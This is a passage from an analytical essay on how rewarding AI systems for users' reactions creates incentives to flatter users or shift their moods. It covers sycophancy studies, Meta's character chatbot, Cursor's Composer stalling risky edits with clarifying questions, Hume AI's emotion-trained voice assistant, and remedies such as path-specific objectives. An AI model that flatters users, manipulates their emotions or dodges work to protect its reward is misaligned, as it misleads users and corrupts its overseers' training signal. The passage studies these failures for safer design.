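Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 interactions with another deployed chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model then flagged interactions that might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In some of these, Claude openly flattered the user, for example by confirming their belief that they were being persecuted. The flagged interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

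The ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. The share of thumbs-up was again above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and the conversation showed signs of harm, often including regret. Rewarding a chatbot for thumbs-up would therefore do less to discourage harms that users don't notice.

These ratings cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give one, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful influence, they picked the reply the model scored highest from up to 32. Choosing among more replies did not much change how often harmful influence occurred, so the reward model neither reproduced nor counteracted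 the tendency in users' raw ratings. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which the main reward limited sycophancy only until the company added users' ratings to it.

Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that biases in people's preferences make the reward favour agreement, and that this bias in the reward predicts which way a model's behaviour will change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three openly published families of models through every stage of training. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly before training on preferences, when the models learn from large collections of text and from example answers.

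Both could be right. Early training may determine how often a model flatters at first, while preferences may determine how strongly later training reinforces the flattery. The openly published models did not learn from a company's live ratings, so their history cannot show what happened to GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if live tests with users looked good. It also promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight.

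When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and rewarded low scores. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scored 0.052 on a set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If the same grader was used in both training and testing, some of this improvement may be sycophancy that the grader failed to detect. Even so, the results suggest that a company can greatly reduce flattery by penalising it directly.

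A penalty on flattery need not affect a cheerful tone, because a grader that checks for undue agreement could give full marks to a cheerful, accurate answer. OpenAI still uses some of the public's reactions. The router that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question learns partly from how often users prefer its responses. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. But it also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, and HH had done so well on return visits. OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance, which might detect some of the harm from a chatbot that wins people over with warmth.

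Fortune (2026) reported that some users protested OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o each day. They had stayed with it for months, so their attachment is weak evidence of what most users want. But it shows that a small group can value a chatbot's tone very highly, which matters if a chatbot can distinguish those users from others.

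### Later chatbots that learn from the public

A second team at Meta decided against training directly on users' reactions. The team's paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would keep chatting.

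They found four problems with such predictions:

- People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when thanks and good wishes are common. This is the same bias that taught the other Meta chatbot to say goodbye.
- People rarely rewarded a clarifying question but did reward the answer that came after it, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different mix of positive and negative reactions from others, such as making images. A model could predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.
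- The predictions relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed before the reply.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the predictions of thumbs-up and continued chatting only to help select example replies for training. Their main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. In live tests, they averaged each user's engagement before comparing groups, so that one person's many messages weren't treated as independent.

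The model still became more cheerful. The share of its replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% in the first version to 60% in the last. The main reward came from annotators, so a chatbot can evidently become more cheerful without being rewarded for the public's hearts. Engagement also rose over the same period, but the team changed many other things between versions, so the rise can't be attributed to tone.

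The evidence on emojis is also mixed. Their use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Users' time or activity (the team does not say exactly what it measured) rose by 18.2% with version 11 but fell by 2.9% with version 12. The researchers cut back on emojis after version 12 failed, but that version had other problems, including signs that training had optimized too hard for an unreliable reward model.

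The team also hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them directly. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If so, tone can also spread from the conversation to the chatbot, and finding that cheerful chatbots have cheerful users would not show which had influenced the other. But the reward model could still detect cheerful words, so the chatbot may instead have learned to write more cheerfully and added emojis as part of that style.

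A reward with no emotional content can distort behaviour just as easily. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, updates its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, using rewards based on how programmers respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of the reward depended on the model's edits to people's code, and that the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Meta's chatbot had changed in the opposite direction, asking fewer questions because hearts came at the end of chats. When Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was making fewer edits, they changed the reward. A gradual rise in cheerfulness would be harder to spot, because most companies would take it for an improvement.

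## Voice assistants that respond to the user's tone

Every sentence that someone says to a voice assistant has a tone, whereas users of Meta's chatbot left a heart on about one message in a thousand. Software can estimate the speaker's emotion from pitch, rhythm and loudness, and the assistant can choose a tone for its answer. If the designers score the tone of the person's next sentence and use that score as a reward, training will favour whatever makes people sound pleased. That may include a cheerful voice from the assistant, because people's moods and voices shift towards the tone they hear.

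Frequent scores also make small effects easier to learn. By the sample-size formula for averages, detecting an effect of d = 0.1 on the tone of the user's next sentence takes about 1,570 replies per option, compared with 228,000 prompts for the rise in hearts. The voice figure is too low because sentences from the same caller are not independent, but a busy call centre could still collect enough replies quickly.

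The New York company Hume AI has talked about training of this kind since at least 2023. According to Contrary Research, the psychologist Alan Cowen founded the company in 2021, after leading a Google team that worked on emotion. Its best-known product is the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), a voice assistant that other companies build into their own services.

### Reacting during a call

Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* describes what happens when a customer connects EVI to an outside language model:

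1. EVI transcribes the caller's words and scores their tone of voice.
2. It sends the words and the scores, converted to text, to the language model.
3. The language model writes a reply.
4. Hume's own speech model performs the reply, choosing a tone and speed that suit the text and the conversation so far.

According to Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, the assistant responds to frustration with an apologetic tone and to sadness with sympathy, and otherwise matches the caller's calmness, interest or excitement. Matching could reinforce the caller's mood, since an excited caller may become more excited on hearing an excited voice.

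None of these steps changes the model, so EVI could soothe thousands of callers without learning anything from them. Its responses could still do harm. Ben Bland, who helped write ethical standards for empathic AI, told Marketplace (2024) that people are more likely to make unnecessary purchases in certain emotional states. A company could use that knowledge in a fixed sales script.

The calls do produce the data that training would need. EVI scores the expression in both its own sentences and the caller's, and stores the scores. But training on these records would have to account for how EVI adapts to the caller. Suppose frustrated callers score 60 out of 100 for frustration before an apologetic reply and 50 after it, while calm callers score 10 before and after a neutral one. Comparing only the later scores would suggest that apologies make people frustrated. Using the change in score instead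 would credit the apology with the whole 10-point drop, although some callers would have calmed down anyway.

### What Hume said about learning from reactions

Cowen described the closed loop in a December 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*. He said that "we can use people's reactions in video as reinforcement for the language model", over minutes or hours, or over days for people who kept using a product. The model would learn to use language that made people happier and to give answers that left them satisfied rather than frustrated. He called this implicit feedback and argued that it would scale better than asking people for ratings.

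When Hume released EVI in March 2024, Cowen again argued in Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we’re sad or happy are coming* that ratings were superficial and error-prone, and that an AI that learned from "proxies of human happiness" could update its knowledge with every new person it talked to. Hume wrote on its website that EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction".

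Later descriptions are vaguer about where the reward comes from. In *Introducing EVI 3* (2025), Cowen wrote that Hume had used reinforcement learning to teach the third version "the preferred qualities of any human voice". Contrary Research uses almost the same words to explain "reinforcement learning from human expression", Hume's name for its method. The name suggests that the reward comes from how people react, but the explanation suggests it comes from which voices they prefer. Neither source says who those people were or how Hume recorded their preferences.

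In January 2026 Cowen left for Google, and Andrew Ettinger, a former executive at the data company Appen, replaced him as CEO. Hume AI (2026) announced that it had also given Google a non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. According to HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026), about seven engineers went to Google DeepMind, and the licence was meant to improve the voice and emotional abilities of Google's Gemini models. The article also reports that Hume uses reinforcement learning from human expression in a "voice gym" to train voice models to sound more realistic and empathic.

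Hume still offers EVI, but now presents itself mainly as a supplier to other developers. The company calls itself a "data and evaluation layer" for voice AI on its *About* page, and says on its home page that five of seven leading AI laboratories are users. Its idea of a good voice could therefore influence other companies' assistants.

### From users' reactions to raters' judgements

Hume AI's 2026 article *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* differs most from what Cowen said in 2023. In the article, the reward comes from recordings labelled by many human raters, who judge, for example, whether the assistant's delivery suited the moment and whether it responded to what the caller's voice conveyed.

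Over the years, Hume has named recorded reactions, live users and raters as possible sources of reward. It has not disclosed which of these it used to train any released version of EVI, so its marketing claim that EVI learned from users' reactions remains unverified.

The source of the reward affects what the assistant can gain. If raters score only the assistant's delivery, it earns nothing for spreading a good mood to the caller, and it should lose reward for answering bad news cheerfully. But raters hear the voice too, and if its warmth puts them in a better mood, they may rate the assistant's answers more generously.

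As early as 2023, Cowen said that satisfaction ratings in customer service were noisy, because a customer may be unhappy about something the company cannot control, or may be "just a jerk". He preferred to have a manager listen to 100 or 200 calls and judge whether they went well, then train a model to predict those judgements. A manager might notice that a caller sounded cheerful but still had no refund, while a score based on the caller's voice would not reflect the missing refund.

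Hume also wants developers to keep the reward for emotional quality separate from the reward for completing the task, so that an assistant cannot make up for abandoning the task by sounding warm. If training then adds the two scores together, a gain in warmth can still outweigh a loss on the task.

In November 2026 Hume released a model that predicts raters' judgements, according to company announcements reproduced in Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026). A developer submits a recording with a question and a list of possible answers, and the model estimates how likely each answer is. One use Hume suggests for the results is guiding reinforcement learning. At $0.28 per 1,000 questions, scoring a million replies with one question each would cost $280.

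Whether this creates an incentive for emotional contagion depends on the question. The table lists three of Hume's examples, each treated as a hypothetical reward.

| Question | Whose speech it scores | How an assistant could raise the score without being more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| How patient does the agent sound? | Assistant's | Speak slowly and gently |
| Does the customer sound frustrated? | Caller's | Use a soothing voice, or wear the caller down until they give up |
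| Does the reply address what the caller asked? | Assistant's | Repeat the request before giving a useless answer |

Only the question about frustration rewards the assistant for changing the caller's mood. The question about patience rewards its display directly.

In one test, people chose which of two voices sounded more natural. The model picked the majority's choice 68.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a single rater. Because such models make mistakes, a voice model trained on their ratings could learn to make sounds that they overrate. Hume advises developers to check the model's answers against those of representative human raters.

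### Are happy voices evidence of happy people?

Cowen bases his case for learning from expressions on his view of well-being. In the interview, he defined happiness as positive emotion in the moment, and well-being as happiness combined with people's satisfaction when they reflect on their lives. He wanted to track many kinds of expression over long periods because no single measure captures well-being.

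Cowen gave the example of an assistant told to make someone's bank account as full as possible by next week, which might succeed in a way the person would regret. If the assistant could predict the person's well-being as accurately as their bank balance, and gave well-being priority, it would choose a better way or refuse. Cowen thought such prediction was possible because people's expressions and reactions over time show their well-being, and recordings of these exist. He called optimising for well-being over long periods the solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people really want.

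The long time scale is the best part of this argument, because thumbs-up ratings often miss harms that people notice only later, and months of someone's expressions might reveal them. But expressions are evidence of how someone's life is going only if their life causes them. In most recordings, people may sound happy because things are going well. An assistant with an expressive voice can also make people sound happy through emotional contagion, without improving their lives, and training would reward it for doing so.

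Measuring mood over a longer period doesn't remove this problem if the assistant is present for every measurement. Suppose someone calls 20 times in a month. Solving a recurring problem makes them sound 5 points happier on every call, which adds 100 points to the month's total. A cheerful voice that lifts their tone by 5 points for only a minute or two adds the same 100 points if the assistant uses it on every call. The two approaches would earn different rewards only if people tired of the voice.

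Hume's measurements cannot show whether a user feels an emotion, because they estimate what listeners would hear in the user's voice. The company's FAQ warns that a label such as "amusement" does not imply that the person feels amused. In the training data for its October 2026 models, most of the emotional speech was performed, and the photographs of faces came from people who were copying an expression in another picture. A smile copied from a robot should therefore score as highly as any other smile that looks the same.

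Cowen accepted that a real test would need years of data on whether an AI improved people's lives. In the meantime, he proposed that models learn from existing recordings of how people affect one another. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Hume AI News & Updates* lists a 2026 research competition for which Hume supplied 743 hours of two-person conversations. The tasks included predicting how speakers influence each other. A model that does this well could help an assistant avoid upsetting people, and could also work out which tone of voice makes a caller sound happiest.

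### No published test of the training

Hume has not published an evaluation of how its emotion-based training affects users. Its tests of EVI 3 compared finished products. In a blind comparison, people talked for one to three minutes with EVI 3 and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, trying to get each to say something interesting. They rated EVI 3 higher on average for amusement, empathy and five other qualities. In other tests, people asked assistants to speak in 30 emotions and styles, or acted out nine emotions themselves to see whether the assistant recognised them.

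These results suggest that EVI 3 had an expressive voice and that people enjoyed a short conversation with it. They do not show what the reinforcement learning contributed, because the products differed in many other ways. A useful test would compare the same model before and after that training, and measure both how callers sounded and whether they solved their problems.

Contrary Research also reports that a customer-service company resolved 20% more problems after adopting EVI. That figure reflects everything that changed when the company switched, so it is weak evidence about the effect of responding to tone.

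### Experiments with expressive synthetic voices

In 2019, the linguist Michelle Cohn and her colleagues Chun-Yen Chen and Zhou Yu added interjections such as "Wow!" and fillers such as "um" to the speech of Gunrock, a chatbot that Amazon Alexa users could talk to at home. Across 5,527 users, each addition improved the ratings people gave at the end of their conversations, and the two together improved them further. In a separate experiment, people who only listened to conversations also preferred the ones with interjections, but they did not prefer the ones with fillers.

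This comes close to measuring the own-expression effect, with users' ratings as the reaction. Rewarding an assistant for those ratings would have given it an incentive to say "Wow!" more often. But an interjection is a word as well as a display, and users may have taken it as a sign that the chatbot was listening. Cohn's team did not measure whether users sounded or felt more excited themselves. The different result for fillers is also a reason for caution about replacing users with raters, because people may respond to a voice differently when they take part in a conversation than when they overhear it.

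In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial that looked at well-being. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

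At first sight, people who used the voices were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, but these advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. In all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more.

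With about 327 people per group, the trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations between voices, by the sample-size formula for averages, but it could have missed smaller harms or benefits. The researchers made the voice engaging by changing the chatbot's instructions, which can alter its words as well as its tone. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare them with people who didn't.

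The trial gives no reason to think that an engaging voice is harmful in itself, at least over a month. It is weaker evidence about an assistant rewarded for its users' moods, because the engaging voice came from fixed instructions, not from training on what made people sound happy.

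## How to detect the effect and reduce the incentive

In the studies of Tega, Meta's chatbot and ChatGPT's voices, other things changed along with the agent's expression, so we can't tell how much of people's reaction was due to the expression. A better test randomly assigns both how well the agent performs and what expression it shows.

### Varying success and expression separately

In a test of the fetching robot from the worked example, a computer decides at random on each trial whether the robot brings the right or wrong object and, in a separate draw, whether it then smiles or keeps a neutral face. A camera records whether the person smiles. The table gives invented smile rates.

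| | Neutral face | Smiling | Effect of smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Failure | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Effect of success | +0.30 | +0.30 | |

The own-expression effect is 0.15 and the task effect is 0.30. Smiling adds the same amount after a failure as after a success. With a different person on each trial, about 75 trials per cell (300 in all) would be enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.15. That is fewer than the worked example needed, because here the researchers know whether each trial succeeded and can compare successes with successes and failures with failures.

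Suppose the rate in the last cell, for a robot that smiles after failing, is 0.15 instead of 0.35. Smiling still adds 0.15 after a success but subtracts 0.05 after a failure, perhaps because people find it rude or odd. The average effect is 0.05, which is wrong for both situations. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of smiling depends on whether the robot succeeded.

The robot's best strategy also changes. If it succeeds on a share s of trials, smiling every time adds 0.15s − 0.05(1 − s) to its average reward, which is negative when s is below 25%. Smiling only after successes adds 0.15s, which is always better. A robot that learns to do this earns 0.65 for a success and 0.20 for a failure, a difference of 0.45, so smiling strengthens its incentive to do the task well. With the original numbers, the trained robot would smile every time and still earn only 0.30 more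 for a success than for a failure.

Interactions take more data to detect than main effects. This one needs about 150 trials per cell, and showing that smiling after a failure backfires, rather than having no effect, would take about 900 per cell. The experiment with the filmed hotel clerk had the same two-by-two design and found an interaction for satisfaction.

Researchers have to stage some failures, as Cui's team did with the badly driven bus. They can stage a dropped cup, but they shouldn't stage a mistake by a carer who gives out medicine. For a chatbot, they would need two versions of each reply with the same facts but different tones, and people should check that the facts match.

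The test shows that an expression changes people's reactions, but people could be smiling because they are polite or amused, not because of contagion. The test also covers only the expressions the researchers chose. A trained agent may have found a more effective one, so researchers need to examine the agent as well.

### Freezing, replaying and waiting

Suppose training has raised the robot's reward, the smile rate, from 0.35 to 0.50. To find out why, researchers can restore the face's pre-training behavior, keep the rest of the learned policy and test the robot on new people. If the smile rate drops to 0.37, the robot's expression accounts for 0.13 of the gain and better fetching for about 0.02. If the rate stays at 0.50, the robot's expression did not cause the gain.

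Freezing the robot's face does not rule out contagion through other displays, such as a warmer voice, just as removing written laughter left Larson's chatbot with its emoji. An expression may also help with the task, as when a robot nods to show that it has heard someone. Researchers should therefore record task success during the test, or they could mistake a loss of useful communication for a loss of contagion.

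To separate the effect of the robot's smiling from the effect of its timing, experimenters can replay its expressions out of time with the person, as in one of Diego-San's four conditions. If people smile on 35% of trials with a neutral robot, 44% with replayed smiles and 50% with live ones, then the robot's smiling adds 9 percentage points and good timing adds another 6.

However, replay also puts some smiles after failures, where they may annoy people. The 0.06 could then reflect harm from bad timing rather than a benefit from good timing. Researchers can reduce this problem by replaying smiles recorded after successes only after other successes. If the live and replayed versions did equally well in a large enough sample, that would rule out an important role for timing but not contagion, because people can also return a badly timed smile.

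Neither check shows whether the extra smiles did anyone any good. To find out, researchers have to measure an outcome later, preferably when the agent isn't there to influence it. For example, a person could give a tutor's pupils a vocabulary test a week afterwards. Where no test exists, researchers could let people try both versions, tell them how the versions differ and what each was rewarded for, and then let them choose which to keep.

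If the trained tutor gets more smiles than the original but its pupils learn no more words, the smiles were a poor reward for a tutor. This comparison needs more pupils than the first Tega study had. If the pupils do learn more, researchers can't tell from that result alone whether the tutor's expression or its teaching was responsible, so they would also need to freeze the expression. Informed preference has a weakness too, because people can become attached to an agent's warmth and choose the agent for that reason, even when they know how the warmth came about.

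### Two paths to the same reward

These tests measure an incentive that designers can often spot before they build anything. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, proposed drawing the agent's decision, its reward and everything relevant in between, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another. For the fetching robot, two paths lead to the reward:

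- how the robot fetches → whether it succeeds → whether the person smiles → reward
- what the robot's face shows → the person's mood or mimicry → whether the person smiles → reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that, in such a diagram, an agent can have an incentive to control something exactly when a path runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to the reward. The person's mood is on such a path, so the robot can have an incentive to control it. For the EMPATHIC bus, the lower path did not exist. A tutor rewarded only for test scores might cheer children up by accident, but it would have no incentive to do so unless cheerful children scored higher.

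*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal definition of intention, under which an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on the same kind of path from its decision to its reward. If designers cut the path, they rule out both the incentive and, in this technical sense, the intent.

*Agent Incentives* applies the idea to software that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Emotional users may click more predictably, so the software can gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The paper proposes rewarding the software for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the original user would have made, so that it gains nothing by changing the user.

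For the robot, the equivalent would be a model that predicts a person's smile from the task result alone, without data on the robot's face. Meta also used a separately trained, fixed model, but its input included the chatbot's messages, so warmer messages still earned higher scores. If the robot in the training data smiled mainly when it succeeded, the model would attribute some of the effect of the robot's smile to its success. Data from the two-by-two test avoid this problem because the robot's smiles were assigned at random.

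A diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, and Everitt and colleagues point out that someone has to know which arrows to include. Here, the evidence on emotional contagion justifies including an arrow for it, and the two-by-two test measures how strong the incentive is.

### Incentives that training hides

Designers might try to avoid the problem by training an agent only on immediate reactions. A robot rewarded for a smile in the next few seconds seems to have no reason to put people in a good mood for tomorrow. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, calls such an incentive present but hidden, because the behaviour would raise the agent's reward but the agent acts as if it would not.

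The researchers built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether learning methods keep incentives hidden. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The agents learned only from the current round's reward, so they were supposed to defect every time.

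With ordinary training, they did. But when the researchers trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, many learned to cooperate, because this selection favoured agents that had benefited from their own earlier choices. Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs even without selection. Its agents usually repeated their last action, so they were often cooperating again when they received the reward for earlier cooperation, and they credited the reward to the later choice.

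Both mistakes could happen with smiles. A company might train each version of a chatbot only on immediate reactions but keep whichever version has the happiest users after a month. That selection would favour versions that influence people's moods over weeks. A robot that smiles often might also work among people it has already cheered up, and attribute their good mood to its latest smile.

Designers could write a unit test for contagion by simulating a person who smiles at the rates in the two-by-two table and checking whether the learner first improves its fetching or its smile. The test takes few resources and puts nobody at risk. It evaluates the learning method but doesn't show whether real people react as the simulated person does.

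The paper's remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it made. It greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in the unit tests but did not work in a simulated news recommender. For household robots, it would mean sending each family a different robot every day. That might remove the incentive to create a lasting mood, but a robot would still be rewarded for every smile that people returned immediately.

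### Rewarding only the effects that count

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, deal with things they call delicate, which are hard to define a good reward for and easy to damage through deliberate influence. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and moods seem to qualify too. Instead of deciding what mood a person should be in, designers remove the agent's reason to influence it. The agent scores each action by

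the reward it would expect with the task result of that action, but with the person's mood as it would have been under a default action.

If the robot's default is a neutral face, a success scores 0.30 more than a failure (0.50 versus 0.20), and smiling doesn't change either score.

In a toy example from the paper, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, which earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, which earns 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent uses the short path, so it can respond to the delicate state, here the person's position, without trying to change it. A tutor trained this way could likewise notice that a child is tired and choose an easier exercise.

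The ice-cream agent earns 1 point instead of 10, so the method can reduce reward, as intended. Designers also have to choose the default, which affects how much success is worth when expression and success interact. If the last cell of the two-by-two table is 0.15, success is worth 0.30 when the default is a neutral face and 0.50 when it is a smile.

Estimating the undisturbed mood is also difficult. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, assume a rule for how moods change, or use the mood the person started with. For a single smile after a single task, the two-by-two test gives the answer directly. Over longer periods, a smile today may make a child work harder tomorrow, and experiments generally cannot separate that effect from the smile's direct effect on mood without further assumptions.

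Removing an incentive also leaves side effects in place. When Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on the simulated recommender, users' tastes drifted less but still drifted. Accuracy hardly suffered, and training took at most 15% longer. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, a robot with no incentive to smile may still do so out of habit, and people will still smile back. That is probably harmless in most cases, but the method is safe only where accidental influence rarely does damage.

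### What the simpler remedies cost

Most designers will want an easier method, so the next table shows the results of three changes to the robot's reward: subtracting 0.15 whenever the robot smiles, counting the average smile rate only up to 0.40, and counting a person's smile only if the task succeeded.

| Robot's behaviour | Original reward | Subtract 0.15 for smiling | Cap at 0.40 | Count only after success |
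|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, succeeds 50% of the time | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.250 |
| Neutral, 60% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.300 |
| Neutral, 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| Smiling, 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Smiling, 10% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.065 |

Subtraction works well in this example because the estimate is exactly right, but in practice the effect of a smile might vary between people. If a smile added 0.25 with some people and 0.05 with others, subtracting the average of 0.15 would still leave a gain of 0.10 with the more responsive people, and an agent that could recognise them would smile mostly at them. The effect may also fade as people get used to the robot, so designers would have to keep measuring it by randomising the robot's expression on some trials for as long as the agent keeps learning. They would also have to watch for displays they had not thought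 to subtract.

Capping the reward from reactions cuts the gain from smiling from 0.15 to 0.05 but also removes the reward for getting better at the task. A neutral robot reaches the cap when it succeeds 67% of the time, and a smiling one reaches it at 17%. Once a robot reaches the cap, it earns nothing more by improving, so a cap makes sense only if the task has a separate reward. Giving reactions a smaller weight also has a weakness, since Meta's chatbot said goodbye far more often even with the lighter weight on hearts.

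Requiring success first works well when the robot usually fails, since the smiling robot that succeeds 10% of the time now earns almost nothing. But a robot that succeeds half the time still gains more by smiling (0.075) than by raising its success rate to 60% (0.05). This remedy also depends on a measure of success that the agent can't fake. Designers who have such a measure could reward success directly and use people's reactions only to choose between equally successful ways of doing the task, such as handing over a cup gently or abruptly.

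If designers set the robot's expression in advance, training cannot teach it to smile. Park's team did this with the later version of Tega. But the robot then cannot discover when encouragement helps, and the designers may choose badly, as may have happened with the smiling teacher Michael. A rule such as "smile after every success" keeps some warmth without letting training adjust it, but the rule must not attach smiles to actions the robot can repeat at will, such as giving hints. A chatbot's tone is harder to set in advance because the same words carry both the answer and the tone.

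Rewarding an AI tutor for outcomes, such as words learned or problems solved, gives it no credit for a child's smile unless the smile helps the child learn. This takes more time and data, because a child might smile a hundred times in a week but take only one test, and many things besides the tutor affect the score. Tests can also fail to measure things that matter, such as whether the child still enjoys learning.

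For a robot with a clear task, the best option is probably to reward success or later outcomes, control its facial expressions with a fixed rule, and run the two-by-two test from time to time. Subtraction and path-specific objectives are more useful when the agent needs to choose its own tone and designers have the resources to run the experiments. A cap or a smaller weight is the weakest choice on its own, because it leaves the incentive in place and makes the behaviour harder to notice.

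### When warmth is part of the job

A nurse who cheers up a frightened patient is doing the job well, and a tutor's encouragement may keep a child going after a mistake. Training all warmth out of robots that do similar work would be a loss. A path-specific objective that ignored every effect on mood would also ignore helpful effects like these.

But good reasons for warmth are not good reasons for counting smiles. If encouragement helps a child learn, there is a further path to the reward:

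- the tutor's expression → the child keeps trying → the child learns → reward for learning

A tutor rewarded for its students' learning can discover this path and has no incentive to keep displays that only produce smiles. Rewarding smiles gives it no incentive to distinguish those displays from ones that help students learn. Designers also shouldn't assume that a particular kind of warmth helps, since Michael's smile did not clearly help his students. Researchers can settle such questions with the two-by-two test if they measure learning instead of smiles.

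Companionship and comfort are harder cases, because a better mood is what people want from them. There is no separate task at which the agent can succeed or fail, so the two-by-two test can vary only the agent's expression. Researchers can still check whether the person feels better an hour or a month later, when the agent is not there. They can also ask people whether they would keep the agent's cheerful manner, knowing that training had selected it for making them smile. Many might say yes, and if they are also doing well, there is little reason to overrule them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes an agent with no incentive to change people from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. The aim is to remove the agent's incentive to change someone's mood as a way to earn reward, while leaving people free to enjoy its company.

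### Legal limits

The laws that restrict some of these systems mostly regulate how they read emotions or what harm they cause. The EU has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so scoring the mood of typed messages is allowed. Detecting a smile is also allowed unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A European preschool therefore probably could not use the 2016 version of Tega, which estimated children's emotions from their faces. A robot that only counted smiles might be allowed, even though it would have the same incentive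 to provoke them. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists call centres that track customers' emotions among the uses outside the ban. Such uses count as high-risk, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. The EU also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm, but this ban would rarely cover an agent that only gets people to smile back. China's rules for human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, come closer to regulating the goal of training. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not cater excessively to users in ways that make them emotionally dependent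 and damage their relationships, or design services to control users' psychology. They also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations. The rules do not cover tutoring or customer service that involves no ongoing emotional interaction.
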